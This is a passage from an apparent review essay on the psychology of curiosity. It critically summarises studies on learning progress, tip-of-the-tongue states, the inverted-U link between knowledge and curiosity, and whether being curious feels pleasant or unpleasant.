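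Results for four-year-olds were more mixed. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, analysed data from 87 children who played a touchscreen version of the game. When the children switched characters, they too favoured novelty and expected progress, this time about equally. But as a group they did not get better at guessing. Children who did improve were more likely to stay with a character while they were making progress. Those who performed worse were more likely to leave when their progress was high, and they preferred familiar characters. Some of these children may have cared more about having a familiar companion than about improving their score.

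### Telling progress from luck

People probably can't track their progress accurately over a few guesses. Over 15 attempts, a person who guesses at random will show an average change of about 14 percentage points on the measure that Ten and colleagues used, because it counts falls in performance as well as rises. Someone whose chance of being right climbs steadily from 50% to 90% over the same number of attempts has a true change of only about 16 points. A learner who relied on this measure would often mistake luck for learning. Looking back over more attempts would reduce the error, but the learner would be slower to notice when progress had stopped.

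Poli and colleagues' measure compares one guess with the next, so luck affects it even more. After a wild miss, the next guess is usually closer whether or not the player has learned anything. This matters most for the four-year-olds, who, as a group, did not learn. Some of their progress in the model was probably due to chance.

The two research groups also define progress differently. Ten and colleagues ignored the direction of the change, so a person who was getting worse could score as highly as one who was getting better. Poli and colleagues counted getting worse as negative progress. The experiments therefore support two different rules, and someone whose performance has just collapsed should stay with the task under the first rule but leave it under the second.

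Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for measuring learning progress by how much errors change, regardless of whether they rise or fall. A sudden rise in errors may mean that the task has changed or that the learner has begun to forget it, and both are reasons to return to it. They cite an experiment in which people tried new responses about 5% of the time while a task was stable, but 40% of the time shortly after it changed. They also cite a study of mental arithmetic in which this measure predicted people's behaviour and pupil size better than one that took direction into account. But they acknowledge that researchers have no standard formula for learning progress, and call for experiments that compare the candidate formulas on the same task.

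### On the verge of knowing

Janet Metcalfe's theory of the region of proximal learning holds that people are most curious about what they feel they almost know, since a little more effort may be enough to learn it. The theory covers curiosity about a trivia question that someone has just read for the first time, which learning progress can't explain because the person has no past attempts to compare.

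Metcalfe, Schwartz and Eich (2020), in *Epistemic curiosity and the region of proximal learning*, describe the process step by step. A person who meets a question gathers whatever they can remember or look up. If this produces an answer at once, they give it and feel no extra curiosity. If it does not, or if they learn that their answer is wrong, they judge whether they know enough for further effort to be worthwhile. If they seem to know too little, they give up or their mind wanders. If the answer seems close, they keep searching and become more curious as they go. They also pay more attention, remember the answer better and find it more rewarding.

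The judgement in this process is metacognitive, meaning that it concerns the person's own knowledge, and it can be wrong. Someone may feel close to an answer they have never known, and according to this theory they will still be curious.

Curiosity rises as people approach an answer in both Loewenstein's 1994 theory and that of Metcalfe and colleagues, although Metcalfe and colleagues interpret his theory as predicting that it falls. The two theories differ about people who know very little. Loewenstein thought that these people may not notice the gap in their knowledge, whereas in Metcalfe's theory they notice it and decide that closing it is not worth the effort.

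The tip-of-the-tongue state is the clearest case of almost knowing. In Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom (2017), *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity*, participants tried to answer 82 general-knowledge questions and reported whether they were in this state. They could then ask for the answer. Across this study and related work, Metcalfe and colleagues found that people were about twice as likely to want the answer when it was on the tip of their tongue. This was true whether they had given no answer, a wrong one or even the right one. They later remembered 75% of these answers, compared with 52% of the others.

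People do not seem to know that having an answer on the tip of their tongue gives them a stronger urge to look it up. In a survey, only 25% expected this, while 39% thought the urge would be strongest when they were sure they did not know the answer. The participants in the experiment were therefore probably not just acting on a common belief about curiosity.

The region also moves as people learn. Xu and Metcalfe found that when people studied Spanish vocabulary, novices' minds wandered most during the difficult words and experts' during the easy ones. In other experiments, learners who could choose what to study next tended to pick the easiest words they had not yet learned, and they remembered more when the experimenters followed their choices. Like the learning-progress hypothesis, Metcalfe's theory holds that people stop studying something when they feel they are no longer learning.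 So the two could work together. People might start with what they feel close to knowing and continue for as long as they feel they are making progress.

These results about study and memory are weaker evidence about curiosity. In *The limits of curiosity*, people who were "not sure" whether they knew something remembered it best, as Metcalfe's theory predicts, but their curiosity had no clear effect on what they remembered. Other studies have found that curiosity improves memory. In *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, curious people tended to ask for a hint instead of the full answer, and asking for a hint predicted how well people learned the answer. Perhaps the effort of working out an answer helps learning more than the curiosity that prompts it.

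### Curiosity and the cost of finding out

Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested whether people are less curious about answers that take longer to get, as one might expect if curiosity guides people to the best use of their time. The paper reports three experiments with 419 people. In one, 82 students rated their curiosity about trivia questions after learning that they would have to press a key 15 times (about three seconds) or 60 times (about 12 seconds) to see the answer. Their average curiosity on a seven-point scale was almost the same, at 3.53 for the shorter task and 3.56 for the longer one.

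In the other two experiments, people could choose whether to do the work, and the effort required affected their choices but still not how curious they felt. Eight extra seconds is a short time, and a week's wait might reduce curiosity itself. But the results suggest that curiosity reflects what there is to learn, and that people consider the time and effort separately when they decide what to do.

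This complicates the evidence for learning progress. The experiments with monsters and hedges recorded what people chose to practise, but not how curious they felt at each choice. People may stay with an activity because they are curious about it, because they enjoy succeeding or because switching is a nuisance. In the hedge game, players liked the intermediate character most and the scattered one least, which suggests that enjoyment and learning went together but does not show which guided their choices.

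### Where new questions come from

The models of Dubey and Griffiths and of Ten and colleagues start with a list of things to learn. The learner in the rational analysis already knows what might come up and how likely it is, and the people in the experiments chose from three characters or four families. Real learners have no such list. A child who asks why the moon follows the car thought of the question without being offered it, and a formula for ranking questions can't explain how.

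*Process account of curiosity and interest* (2019), by Kou Murayama, Lily FitzGibbon and Michiko Sakaki, describes curiosity as part of a reward-learning cycle. A person notices a gap in their knowledge, expects the missing information to be rewarding and looks for it. If finding it is rewarding, they come to value further information of the same kind more highly. What they have learned also makes them aware of new gaps, so the cycle starts again. Someone who looks up one bird in the garden may enjoy it, begin to notice other birds and still be reading about them a year later.

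Murayama and colleagues' framework can explain why people with similar abilities develop different interests, since a few rewarding discoveries early on may be enough to send them in different directions. It can also explain why an expert on beetles wants to know more about beetles than anyone else does. The rational analysis does not explain this, because in that analysis learning about an item reduces what remains to be gained from it, so a learner should eventually turn to something else.

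But something must slow the cycle down, or everyone would become absorbed in the first subject they enjoyed. Disappointing answers could do this, because a dull answer should make the next one less attractive. If answers disappoint people as often as Loewenstein thought, though, it is unclear how the cycle starts. A good test would follow the same people for months and measure whether they are more likely to look for related information after a satisfying answer than after a disappointing one.

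Psychologists have long argued over whether curiosity and interest are the same thing. Hidi and Renninger, for example, describe interest as developing in four stages. It begins as a passing reaction to something in the environment and ends as a lasting commitment in which people come up with their own questions. Murayama and colleagues reply that "curiosity" and "interest" are everyday labels for parts of a single process. A person might say "curiosity" when one missing fact is on their mind and "interest" when they have been returning to a subject for years. On this view, researchers should stop looking for the correct definition of either word and study how the process works.

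## Is curiosity strongest at a middling level of knowledge?

Most theories of curiosity allow that people may be most curious when they know something about a question but not everything. A graph of curiosity against knowledge would then be an inverted U. Ten and colleagues discuss seven theories that can produce this curve. The theories differ on where the peak lies and on why people who know very little are less curious.

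### Where each account puts the peak

| Account | People who know nothing | The most curious people |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb's optimal arousal | Put off, because everything is too unfamiliar | Moderately aroused by what they see |
| Berlyne's conflict | Not very curious, because no answer seems likely | Torn between two or more strong answers |
| Loewenstein's information gap | Not very curious, because they don't notice the gap | Close to filling the gap |
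| Metcalfe's region of proximal learning | Not very curious, because the answer seems out of reach | About to remember the answer |
| Theories of efficient learning | Very curious if learning is fastest at the start | Able to learn the most from further study |

Litman's theory has no row because it does not predict a single curve. It links deprivation to answers people have almost remembered, and interest to answers they do not know.

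Researchers have read Loewenstein's theory in two ways. Kang and colleagues, who include Loewenstein, expected curiosity to be highest when people are 50% sure of their guess. They reasoned that a little knowledge sharply increases how much a person wants to know, so the gap first widens and then shrinks. *Piquing Curiosity* takes the theory to mean that curiosity keeps growing as the gap gets smaller. A peak at a middling level of knowledge and a peak just before the gap closes could therefore both count as support for the theory.

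Some results would favour one account over another. If people were most curious about things they knew nothing about, that would suggest a simple preference for novelty. In Metcalfe's theory, curiosity should drop suddenly when the answer comes to mind, whereas in Berlyne's it should fade as one answer grows stronger than the others. Theories of efficient learning predict that the peak in curiosity will move if researchers change how quickly people can learn, and Hebb's theory predicts the same if people are already excited.

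### The trivia curve

The best-known evidence for the inverted U comes from the first of Kang and colleagues' three experiments. The researchers scanned the brains of 19 students while showing them 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). For each question, the students silently guessed the answer, then rated their curiosity and, from 0 to 100%, their confidence in the guess. They then saw the question again, followed by the answer.

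Curiosity was highest when confidence was around 50%. The curve that best fitted the ratings was

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

where P is confidence and curiosity is in standard deviations from each student's own average. This curve peaks at a confidence of 46%, where curiosity is about half a standard deviation above average. It is half a standard deviation below average when students have no confidence in their guess, and 0.9 below when they are certain. For three-quarters of the students, the estimated peak was between 45% and 55%. The correlation between curiosity and P(1 − P) was 0.44, so uncertainty about the guess accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in curiosity.

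The formula describes a parabola, which falls as gradually as it rises, so it could not reveal the curve Metcalfe's theory predicts, which climbs steadily and then drops abruptly at the end. The students could also report that an answer was on the tip of their tongue, but Kang and colleagues left these responses out because there were too few to analyse. The graph is therefore missing the cases in which Metcalfe's theory predicts the most curiosity.

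The scans showed that the left caudate, a region deep in the brain, was more active when students read questions that made them especially curious. The caudate is also active when people expect other rewards, such as winning an auction. Kang and colleagues found no such difference in the nucleus accumbens, another region involved in reward. The difference in the caudate remained after they removed the part of the curiosity ratings that confidence and uncertainty could explain. These results link the caudate to curiosity, but they do not add to the evidence for the inverted U.

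Kang and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish an expected reward from attention or incentive salience using the scans alone, so they ran the experiment in which students spent tokens or waited to see answers. Students waited about 3.7 seconds longer for each standard deviation of extra curiosity. Kang's team took this as evidence that students expected the answers to be rewarding. But incentive salience, as Berridge describes it, would also make people willing to spend tokens or wait, whether or not they expected to enjoy the answer.

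In the scans, when students had guessed wrongly, greater curiosity went with more activity in memory areas as they read the right answer. Kang and colleagues therefore tested memory directly. They gave the questions to 16 more students and invited them back 11 to 16 days later, paying 25 cents for each answer they recalled. Among questions they had first got wrong, the 12 who returned remembered more answers to those that had made them more curious. The link remained after allowing for confidence and uncertainty, but the sample was small.

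### Questions that matter

*On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* reports that Dubey and Griffiths found the same curve in both of their groups before anyone learned how the quiz would work. The paper also reports two new experiments. In one, 41 people in Germany were asked 20 of the trivia questions, and in the other, 38 people were asked 20 questions about COVID-19. Curiosity peaked at medium confidence in both, though the curve was flatter for COVID-19.

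In these two experiments, people also rated how important it was to know each answer. For less important questions, curiosity followed an inverted U as people's confidence in their guess increased. For important questions, curiosity was high when people had no confidence in their guess and fell as they became surer. Importance alone predicted curiosity better than the confidence curve did, with both sets of questions.

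This fits poorly with theories in which people need some knowledge before they can be curious. It also suggests an ordinary explanation for the left half of the trivia curve. People tend to know least about subjects they don't care about, so their curiosity about questions on those subjects would be low even if ignorance itself didn't reduce it.

The importance ratings are an imperfect test of this explanation. People rated curiosity and importance together and may have called a question important because they were already curious about it. To find out how ignorance affects curiosity, a researcher has to change what people know while keeping the question the same.

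### Almost remembering

The evidence that curiosity peaks just before recall comes mainly from tip-of-the-tongue states. In 2005, Litman's team found more curiosity in this state, but they asked only 12 questions and handed out the answers in sealed envelopes at the end, when many people had probably stopped trying to recall the word. Metcalfe and colleagues tried to measure curiosity while people were still trying. An experimenter read the questions aloud to each of 46 students, who had five seconds to answer each one. The students then said whether they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and whether they wanted to see the answer later.

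In a pilot test, many people had asked for every answer, so Metcalfe and colleagues told the students they could see no more than a tenth of the answers. The students asked for 44% of the answers that were on the tip of their tongue and 18% of the others. For questions they had answered correctly, they asked for 24% and 3%, respectively.

This need not contradict a peak at 50% confidence, because the two scales measure different things. A person struggling for a word may be sure that they know it but have no guess, and so no confidence in one. This person would be at the far left of the curve on Kang's scale but at the peak in Metcalfe's theory.

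Ten and colleagues express Metcalfe's theory as a formula:

curiosity ∝ (1 − R) × g(F)

Here F is the feeling of knowing the answer, and g is a function that rises ever more steeply as F grows. R is 1 if the person has recalled the answer and 0 if not, so curiosity rises with F and then drops to zero when the person recalls the answer. The formula doesn't quite fit the students who asked to see answers they had already given, since R should have been 1 for them. It fits better if R becomes 1 only when people accept their own answer as right.

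Other experiments suggest that feeling sure is not enough to end curiosity. *Piquing Curiosity* describes a series in which Metcalfe and others compared people's right and wrong answers. When people were right, their curiosity followed an inverted U. When they were wrong but very confident, they were more curious than equally confident people who were right, although nobody had yet told them about the mistake. They may have faintly sensed that something was wrong. If so, a confidence rating does not capture everything people can tell about their own knowledge.

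A feeling of closeness seems to matter for sights and sounds as well. In the first experiment in *Piquing Curiosity*, 72 students looked at new scenes, some of which had the same layout as a scene they had seen earlier, such as a garden laid out like a junkyard. When students could not recall the earlier scene, they were more curious about it if they felt déjà vu, and more likely to use one of their limited chances to see it. A second experiment found much the same with familiar tunes played in an unfamiliar rhythm.

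Berlyne found something similar in 1954, when he asked people questions about invertebrate animals. They most wanted answers to the questions that felt most familiar. Berlyne attributed this to conflict between what people knew and what they didn't know, but the result fits Metcalfe's theory at least as well, and interest in the animals could also explain it.

### Infants and surprise

Infants cannot rate their confidence, so researchers estimate what infants expect from what they have seen. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-old infants 42 animations in which a patterned box rose and fell, sometimes revealing a toy. The toy always appeared the first time, and after that with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100% across animations. Each animation stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second.

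Kidd and colleagues used a mathematical model to calculate the probability of each event from the events an infant had already seen, and converted that probability into bits of surprise. Infants were least likely to look away from events that carried about 1.25 bits, or a probability of 42%. They looked away more often when an event was easy to predict or very surprising.

The effect in the first experiment was small and only just statistically significant. An event one standard deviation more or less surprising than average made infants about 5% more likely to look away. In a second experiment, toys popped out of three boxes in different orders. A model that took account of which toy tended to follow which gave an increase of about 40%. The model may assume that infants remember more than they do, so its estimate of their surprise is probably rough.

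It is also unclear how closely these results match the trivia curve. The infants reacted to something that had just happened, while the students rated how much they wanted an answer they had not yet seen. An infant who keeps looking after a surprise may be curious about what comes next or still working out what just happened.

Not every study of infants finds a peak. In *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, older infants looked longer at scenes with more edges, which adults tend to find more complex. The number of edges made no difference to how long younger infants or toddlers looked. Perhaps none of the scenes was complex enough to put the older infants off, and the study captured only the rising half of an inverted U. But researchers could explain any rising or falling line this way, so to test for an inverted U they would have to predict how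 much complexity is too much.

That level should also change as infants learn. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* discusses the possibility that learners prefer sources offering slightly more information than they have already mastered. If so, a scene that is moderately complex for one infant would be dull for a more experienced one, and averaging across infants could hide each infant's preference.

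### Telling people how much they know

In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) told people how much they knew instead of asking how confident they were. Participants answered 18 multiple-choice questions about elephant conservation in Botswana, three for each of an article's six chapters. They then chose whether to read or skip each chapter. Before each choice, half of them saw a bar and a message giving their knowledge of the chapter's topic as 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The others saw only the topic.

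The 501 participants in the first experiment did not know they would retake the test afterwards. The 511 in the second were told they would, because Frede and colleagues reasoned that expecting a test would make the chapters more useful. The table gives the odds of reading a chapter for people who saw their score, divided by the odds for people with the same score who did not see it.

| Score | Test not announced | Test announced |
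|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 | 2.5 (not significant) |
| 33% | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 67% | 1.2 (not significant) | 3.7 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Among people who did not see their scores, reading hardly varied with how much they knew. This fits Loewenstein's view that people must notice a gap in their knowledge before it makes them curious.

The shape of the curve is harder to explain. When people did not expect a test, Frede and colleagues predicted an inverted U, but people who saw a score of 0% or 33% were about equally likely to read, and those who saw higher scores were less likely to. When people expected a test, the researchers predicted the most reading at 0%, where there was most to learn, but reading peaked at 33%. These results are close to the reverse of what Dubey and Griffiths's analysis would suggest.

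Few people scored 0%, so either result at that end could be due to chance. Among participants who saw their scores, the analyses included only 33 decisions at 0% in the first experiment and 29 in the second. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing about a chapter has a 42% chance of getting all three questions wrong and the same chance of getting exactly one right. Many people at 33% may therefore have known no more than those at 0%. If so, the difference between them came from the message they saw, and being told "0%" may have discouraged some people.

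The analysis also left out everyone who had read all six chapters or none, which was more than half of the participants in each experiment. In the first experiment, 100 people who had not seen their scores read all six chapters, compared with 76 who had seen them. Leaving these people out removed more keen readers from the group that had not seen their scores, which could exaggerate the benefit of showing people their scores. However, Frede and colleagues report that the first experiment's main findings held when they included everyone.

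People may also have skipped chapters at 100% because the message implied there was nothing left to learn. That fits the idea that curiosity ends when the gap closes, but almost any theory would predict it.

### What counts as knowledge

These studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of knowledge. Kang's team asked how confident people were in a guess, Metcalfe's asked whether an answer felt close, and Kidd's calculated how surprising an event was. Dubey and Griffiths's model starts from how often a person has encountered something before. A person can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, someone who has watched a thousand coin tosses has had a lot of exposure to them but is still only 50% confident about the next.

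*The limits of curiosity* found different curves for two measures in the same experiment. A hundred people looked at 60 blurred pictures of everyday things. For each one, they said whether they knew what it was ("yes", "no" or "not sure") and guessed. They then rated on six-point scales how close the guess was and how much they wanted to know the answer.

Curiosity was the same among people who said "no" and those who were "not sure", and about a tenth of a point lower among those who said "yes". But curiosity also rose steadily with confidence in the guess, by about 0.05 points per point of confidence. The researchers suggest that confident people want to check that they are right, and cite a trivia study by Wade and Kidd with a similar result.

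The students in Kang's study also rated their confidence in a guess, and their curiosity fell as they became certain. Perhaps few people were certain about the blurred pictures, since only a third of the guesses were right. If so, the rising line may match the left half of the trivia curve. Both effects were small, so other differences between the experiments could easily explain the disagreement.

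Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, collected "why" questions posted in 15 Reddit forums in 2023. On average, 92% of the nouns in these questions had appeared in the same forum's discussions of causes and effects during the previous three years. This fits the idea that people are curious about things they already know something about. But the earlier discussions supplied 15 million pairs of causes and effects, so they probably contained most common nouns whether or not anyone was curious about them.

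### A by-product of learning

Ten and colleagues argue that the inverted U is a by-product of people trying to learn as much as they can. They divide the seven theories into two groups. Three are about how a learner with limited time should choose what to study: Dubey and Griffiths's analysis, Son and Sethi's theory of study time, and the learning-progress theory. The other four describe the psychological process that makes people curious. These are Berlyne's, Loewenstein's and Metcalfe's theories, and John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation, which is about how people choose goals.

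In the first group, whether there is an inverted U depends on how people learn. Suppose that a learner makes slow progress at first, then speeds up, then slows down again near mastery. A standard S-shaped curve of this kind is

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where b is competence, from 0 to 1, and t is study time counted from the halfway point. The slope of the curve, which is the rate of progress, works out as b × (1 − b). Progress is 0.09 at a competence of 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 again at 90%. A learner who always chose the task with the fastest progress would therefore choose half-mastered tasks, without having any preference for the middle as such.

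The formula, P(1 − P), is the same as Kang's measure of uncertainty and Atkinson's formula for motivation, in which P is a person's estimate of their chance of success. So people might prefer a half-mastered task because they are learning quickly, because they are unsure how they will do, or because success is neither certain nor impossible. An inverted U with its peak at 50% cannot show which reason is correct. Atkinson's full theory also allows for an upside-down curve, for people who prefer very easy or very hard goals.

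A computer simulation provides an example of a by-product. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* describes a model that chose the order in which it learned eight items. Overall, the orders it chose were of intermediate complexity, though towards the high end. But it began each sequence with the largest possible change and, in three of the four sequences, followed this with the smallest. A researcher who saw only the averages might have wrongly concluded that the model preferred moderate changes.

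Ten and colleagues suggest that the processes in the second group also guide people towards learning. Two competing answers or a feeling of familiarity can each be a sign that a person knows enough to learn more but still has something to learn. The authors call this speculation, and support it with studies in which curious people remembered more. Those studies show that curiosity can help people learn a particular answer, but not that people who follow their curiosity learn more overall than they would by choosing in some other way.

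Tip-of-the-tongue states are a difficult case for this view. The word is already in the person's memory, and according to Metcalfe and colleagues, people usually recall it eventually. Looking it up therefore adds little to what they know, yet this is when they are most eager to do so. A defender could reply that a word is of no use to someone who cannot recall it, and that a quick reminder takes little effort and makes it available again. To decide, researchers would need to compare how much people gain from looking up such words with how much they gain from learning new ones.

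The by-product view explains why the curve varies between studies. Ten and colleagues say that an inverted U shouldn't be expected in every case, because the best thing to learn depends on the learning curve, future needs and what else is available. But if the view allows curiosity to peak, rise or fall as knowledge grows, none of these patterns is strong evidence for it until researchers have measured how people learn the material.

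### An experiment that could separate the theories

The inverted U is evidence against the idea that people always prefer what is newest to them, and against the idea that curiosity simply grows with knowledge. It does little to distinguish between the theories that predict a peak. The drop in curiosity at high levels of knowledge barely tests them, because a person who is certain of an answer has nothing left to find out. The theories disagree more about people who know nothing, and the evidence there is mixed.

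A better experiment would control what people know instead of relying on what they happen to know. Participants would see invented fish, so nobody would already know their names or have a reason to care about one more than another. The experimenter would assign the fish to three groups at random. Participants would never see names for the first group. They would see names for the second group briefly and half forget them by the next day. For each fish in the third group, they would learn two possible names but not which was right. They would then rate how curious they were about each fish's name, with no test or prize to make the answers useful.

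If people simply prefer novelty, they should be most curious about the names they have never seen. Metcalfe's theory predicts more curiosity about the half-forgotten names, and Berlyne's predicts more about the fish with two rival names. To test Loewenstein's theory, the researchers could ask some participants to guess the unseen names and then tell them they were wrong. If people are incurious only because they overlook the gap in their knowledge, being corrected should make them much more curious.

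The researchers could also vary how quickly participants learn about a kind of fish. Some would learn most of what there was to know in the first lesson, and others would make little progress until the third. Theories of efficient learning predict that the first group will be most curious about new kinds of fish and the second about kinds they have already started learning about. Metcalfe's and Berlyne's theories give no reason to expect this difference if the fish being compared seem equally familiar and have equally strong rival names. To test Hebb's theory, the researchers could play loud noise to half of the participants and use pupil size to check that it raised their arousal. The theory predicts that those participants will then prefer more familiar fish.

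Participants should be able to ask for the first letter of a name as well as the whole name. *Curiosity and the desire for agency* found that people close to an answer often prefer a hint, so someone who turns down the full name may still be very curious. If people were equally curious about half-forgotten and disputed names, and less curious about unseen ones, Metcalfe and Berlyne would both be partly right. Placing all three kinds of fish on a single scale from ignorance to knowledge would then hide the difference between nearly remembering one answer and hesitating between two.

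## Is being curious pleasant or unpleasant?

Someone hesitating between two answers may enjoy the puzzle or want it to end. Loewenstein described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation, and *Piquing Curiosity* quotes Berlyne's phrase "condition of discomfort". Researchers who study information as a reward instead describe curiosity as looking forward to something good. Litman's theory allows for both pleasant and unpleasant curiosity.

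All of these theories predict that people will like getting the answer, either because it ends the discomfort or because it is the reward they were looking forward to. Neither their pleasure at the answer nor their willingness to wait for it can therefore show whether being curious is pleasant. Researchers have to find out how people feel before they get the answer.

### Blurred pictures in a scanner

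Jepma, Verdonschot and colleagues (2012), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the induction and relief of perceptual curiosity*, tested Berlyne's version of the theory. They scanned the brains of 19 people looking at pairs of pictures of everyday objects, each for five seconds. Half of the pairs began with a blurred picture, followed either by its clear version or by a clear picture of something else, in which case people never learned what the blurred one showed. The other pairs began with a clear picture.

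Blurred pictures produced more activity than clear ones in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, two regions that also respond to pain, mistakes and disgust. The striatum, which responds to rewards, and the hippocampus, which helps form memories, were more active when the clear version appeared than when an unrelated picture did. In a surprise test afterwards, people remembered an average of 10.4 of the 35 objects that had explained a blurred picture, compared with 6.1 of the 35 unrelated ones.

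This fits the idea that curiosity is unpleasant and the answer comes as a relief, but the activity in the striatum would also fit pleasant anticipation followed by a reward. Jepma and colleagues also found that the cingulate had been more active in the nine people who were most disappointed when a blurred picture stayed unexplained. Their disappointment doesn't show that they had been uncomfortable beforehand, because people who were happily looking forward to the answer would also have been disappointed.

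The researchers inferred discomfort from which brain regions were active, without asking people how they felt while they looked at the blurred pictures. They warn that this kind of "reverse inference" is not logically valid. Fear makes the heart beat faster, but so does running upstairs, so a racing heart doesn't prove that someone is afraid. Similarly, the cingulate and insula are also active during thinking unrelated to discomfort. Participants said they had tried hard to guess what the blurred pictures showed (4.5 on a five-point scale), so the activity could reflect effort.

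Other scans show that the inference would be unreliable. In *Induction and Relief of Curiosity Elicit Parietal and Frontal Activity*, the insula was active when people got the information, and more active the more they learned. In *Leveraging vision to understand curiosity* (2023), people looked at distorted pictures of animals and objects. The cingulate was more active when they were more confident about what they saw, but their curiosity peaked when confidence was low. If cingulate activity measured the discomfort of being curious, we would expect it to be higher when confidence was low.

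In *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence*, Wiggin, Reimann and Jain found activity in the insula when curiosity went unsatisfied. But they were studying why unsatisfied curiosity makes people more likely to indulge themselves in unrelated ways, which they explain by a general desire for rewards. Insula activity might therefore accompany discomfort, craving or learning.

The evidence that anticipating an answer is pleasant is also ambiguous. Kang and colleagues found activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, while people waited for trivia answers. Jepma and colleagues point out that the answer always followed, so the activity could reflect uncertainty, anticipation of the answer, or both. Even if it reflects anticipation, people can anticipate a reward without feeling pleasure.

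### Curious but less happy

Asking people how they feel is more direct. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021) showed people lotteries, each pictured as a vase of 20 red and blue marbles. The computer drew one marble, and its colour decided how much the participant won or lost, from 10 to 90 cents. One group of 34 people rated how curious they were about each outcome, and another 34 rated how happy they were that the lottery would take place.

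The researchers measured uncertainty by the variance of the possible outcomes. If a proportion p of the marbles is worth x cents and the rest are worth y cents, then

variance = p(1 − p)(x − y)²

People became more curious but slightly less happy as the variance of the prize rose. With prizes of 10 and 90 cents, the variance is 1,600 for a vase with ten marbles of each colour and 576 for a vase with 18 of one colour and two of the other.

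The drop in happiness may have had little to do with curiosity, because many people dislike taking risks with money. In half of the blocks, people knew they would see which marble the computer had drawn, and in the other half they knew they would not. If uncertainty bothered them because they wanted to know the outcome, it should have bothered them less when they were about to find out, but knowing they would find out made no difference. A dislike of risk explains this more easily, although people's curiosity didn't depend on whether they would see the outcome either. Van Lieshout and colleagues treat the idea that curiosity is unpleasant as a hypothesis for later work.

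### Half an hour or one minute

*The dynamics of surprise and curiosity* (Noordewier, 2016) reports experiments by Noordewier and Eric van Dijk that varied only how long people expected to wait for missing information. Participants learned that they would see a video of something "with different shades of brown". Some expected to see it in a minute, and others after half an hour of unrelated tasks. All then rated their feelings from 1 to 7. In the second experiment (141 participants), those with the longer wait rated their feelings again just before the video.

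| Average rating | One minute to go | Thirty minutes to go | The second group, just before the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 5.25 | 4.93 | 5.13 |
| Positive feelings | 4.69 | 4.12 | 4.66 |
| Discomfort | 2.33 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

People felt worse when they had a long wait ahead and better once the video was near. The differences in curiosity were not statistically significant, so people who were about equally curious about the same thing felt different depending on when they expected to find out.

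Having more work ahead does not seem to explain why the long-wait group felt worse. Everyone in the laboratory had signed up for an hour of studies, and a further experiment with 194 people tested this explanation directly. The researchers reminded some people with a one-minute wait that another half-hour of studies would follow the video. Their discomfort averaged 2.36, close to the 2.30 of people with the same wait but no reminder, and below the 2.76 of those with a long wait.

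Curiosity is harder to separate from impatience. Nobody in these experiments waited for a video whose contents they already knew, so waiting half an hour for any video might have had a similar effect. Noordewier did ask how annoying people found it not to know what the video was about. In the second experiment the two groups hardly differed. In the third, the people with the longer wait were clearly more annoyed (3.68 against 2.61), but mainly if they had said they were uncomfortable with an unpredictable life. People also gave the second set of ratings just after finishing another study, which may have cheered them up.

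Discomfort was low throughout. Even people facing a half-hour wait reported more positive feelings than discomfort, so "aversive" seems too strong a word for this kind of curiosity. Noordewier suggests that people might feel more discomfort when they are curious about something less entertaining than an online video.

### Ending ignorance and discovering something new

*Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious* (Noordewier and van Dijk, 2020) explains the results by two motives. Curious people want to stop being ignorant, which is unpleasant to think about, and to discover something new, which is pleasant. Both motives are usually present, and how curiosity feels depends on which is stronger. A long wait makes people focus on what they don't know, while a short one lets them think about what they are about to learn.

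By the same reasoning, Noordewier and van Dijk expect curiosity to feel better when people hope for good news, and worse when they are missing one specific fact than when they are wandering around an unfamiliar city. Personality should matter too. In studies they review, people who were more open to new experiences and had less need for structure preferred odd images, such as a hipster on the moon.

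Much of this is still a proposal. The experiments varied the wait, but the researchers cite none that compares how people feel about a specific question with how they feel about aimless exploration. The researchers also know of no study that directly tested how people feel while they are curious about something nasty. The waiting experiments did not measure the two motives separately from the feelings that the motives are supposed to explain. People did rate how close they felt to discovering what the video was about, but this rating nearly repeats what the experimenter had just told them about the wait.

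The prediction about the size of the gap is the least certain. Noordewier and van Dijk expect a small gap to feel worse than a large one, because people who are missing the last piece of a jigsaw think about that piece. They cite Litman's finding that feelings of deprivation are associated with having an answer on the tip of the tongue. But they also mention later work that links this state to positive feelings, perhaps because people sense they are about to discover the answer. Curiosity seems to be more pleasant when the answer will come soon, but it is still unclear whether it is more or less pleasant when only a little information is missing.

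### Can I understand it?

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how people judge their situation. A barking dog may frighten someone who thinks it is loose but not someone who knows it is behind a fence. The psychologist Paul Silvia applied this idea to interest, proposing that people become interested when they judge that something is new or complex and also that they have the skills and knowledge to deal with it. The second judgement is called "coping potential". An abstract painting may not interest a visitor until they read a title that helps them make sense of it. Noordewier cites studies in which people found art more interesting when they understood its meaning.

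Noordewier and van Dijk tested the theory with 100 people and four unusual inventions, including a swarm of robotic flies that clean the house. Half the participants also read a comparison with something familiar, for example that the flies work like a vacuum cleaner made up of many small parts. These participants felt better able to understand the inventions (4.59 against 4.14 on a seven-point scale) and were more interested in them (5.80 against 5.43). Both groups found the inventions about equally new and complex.

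So making something easier to understand, without making it less new, seems to be able to make it more interesting. However, the comparisons included extra details about how the inventions worked, which may have been interesting in themselves. The measure of interest also included wanting to try the product, which partly comes from wanting a cleaner house. Above all, the experiment did not measure whether being interested felt pleasant.

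### Can I live with the answer?

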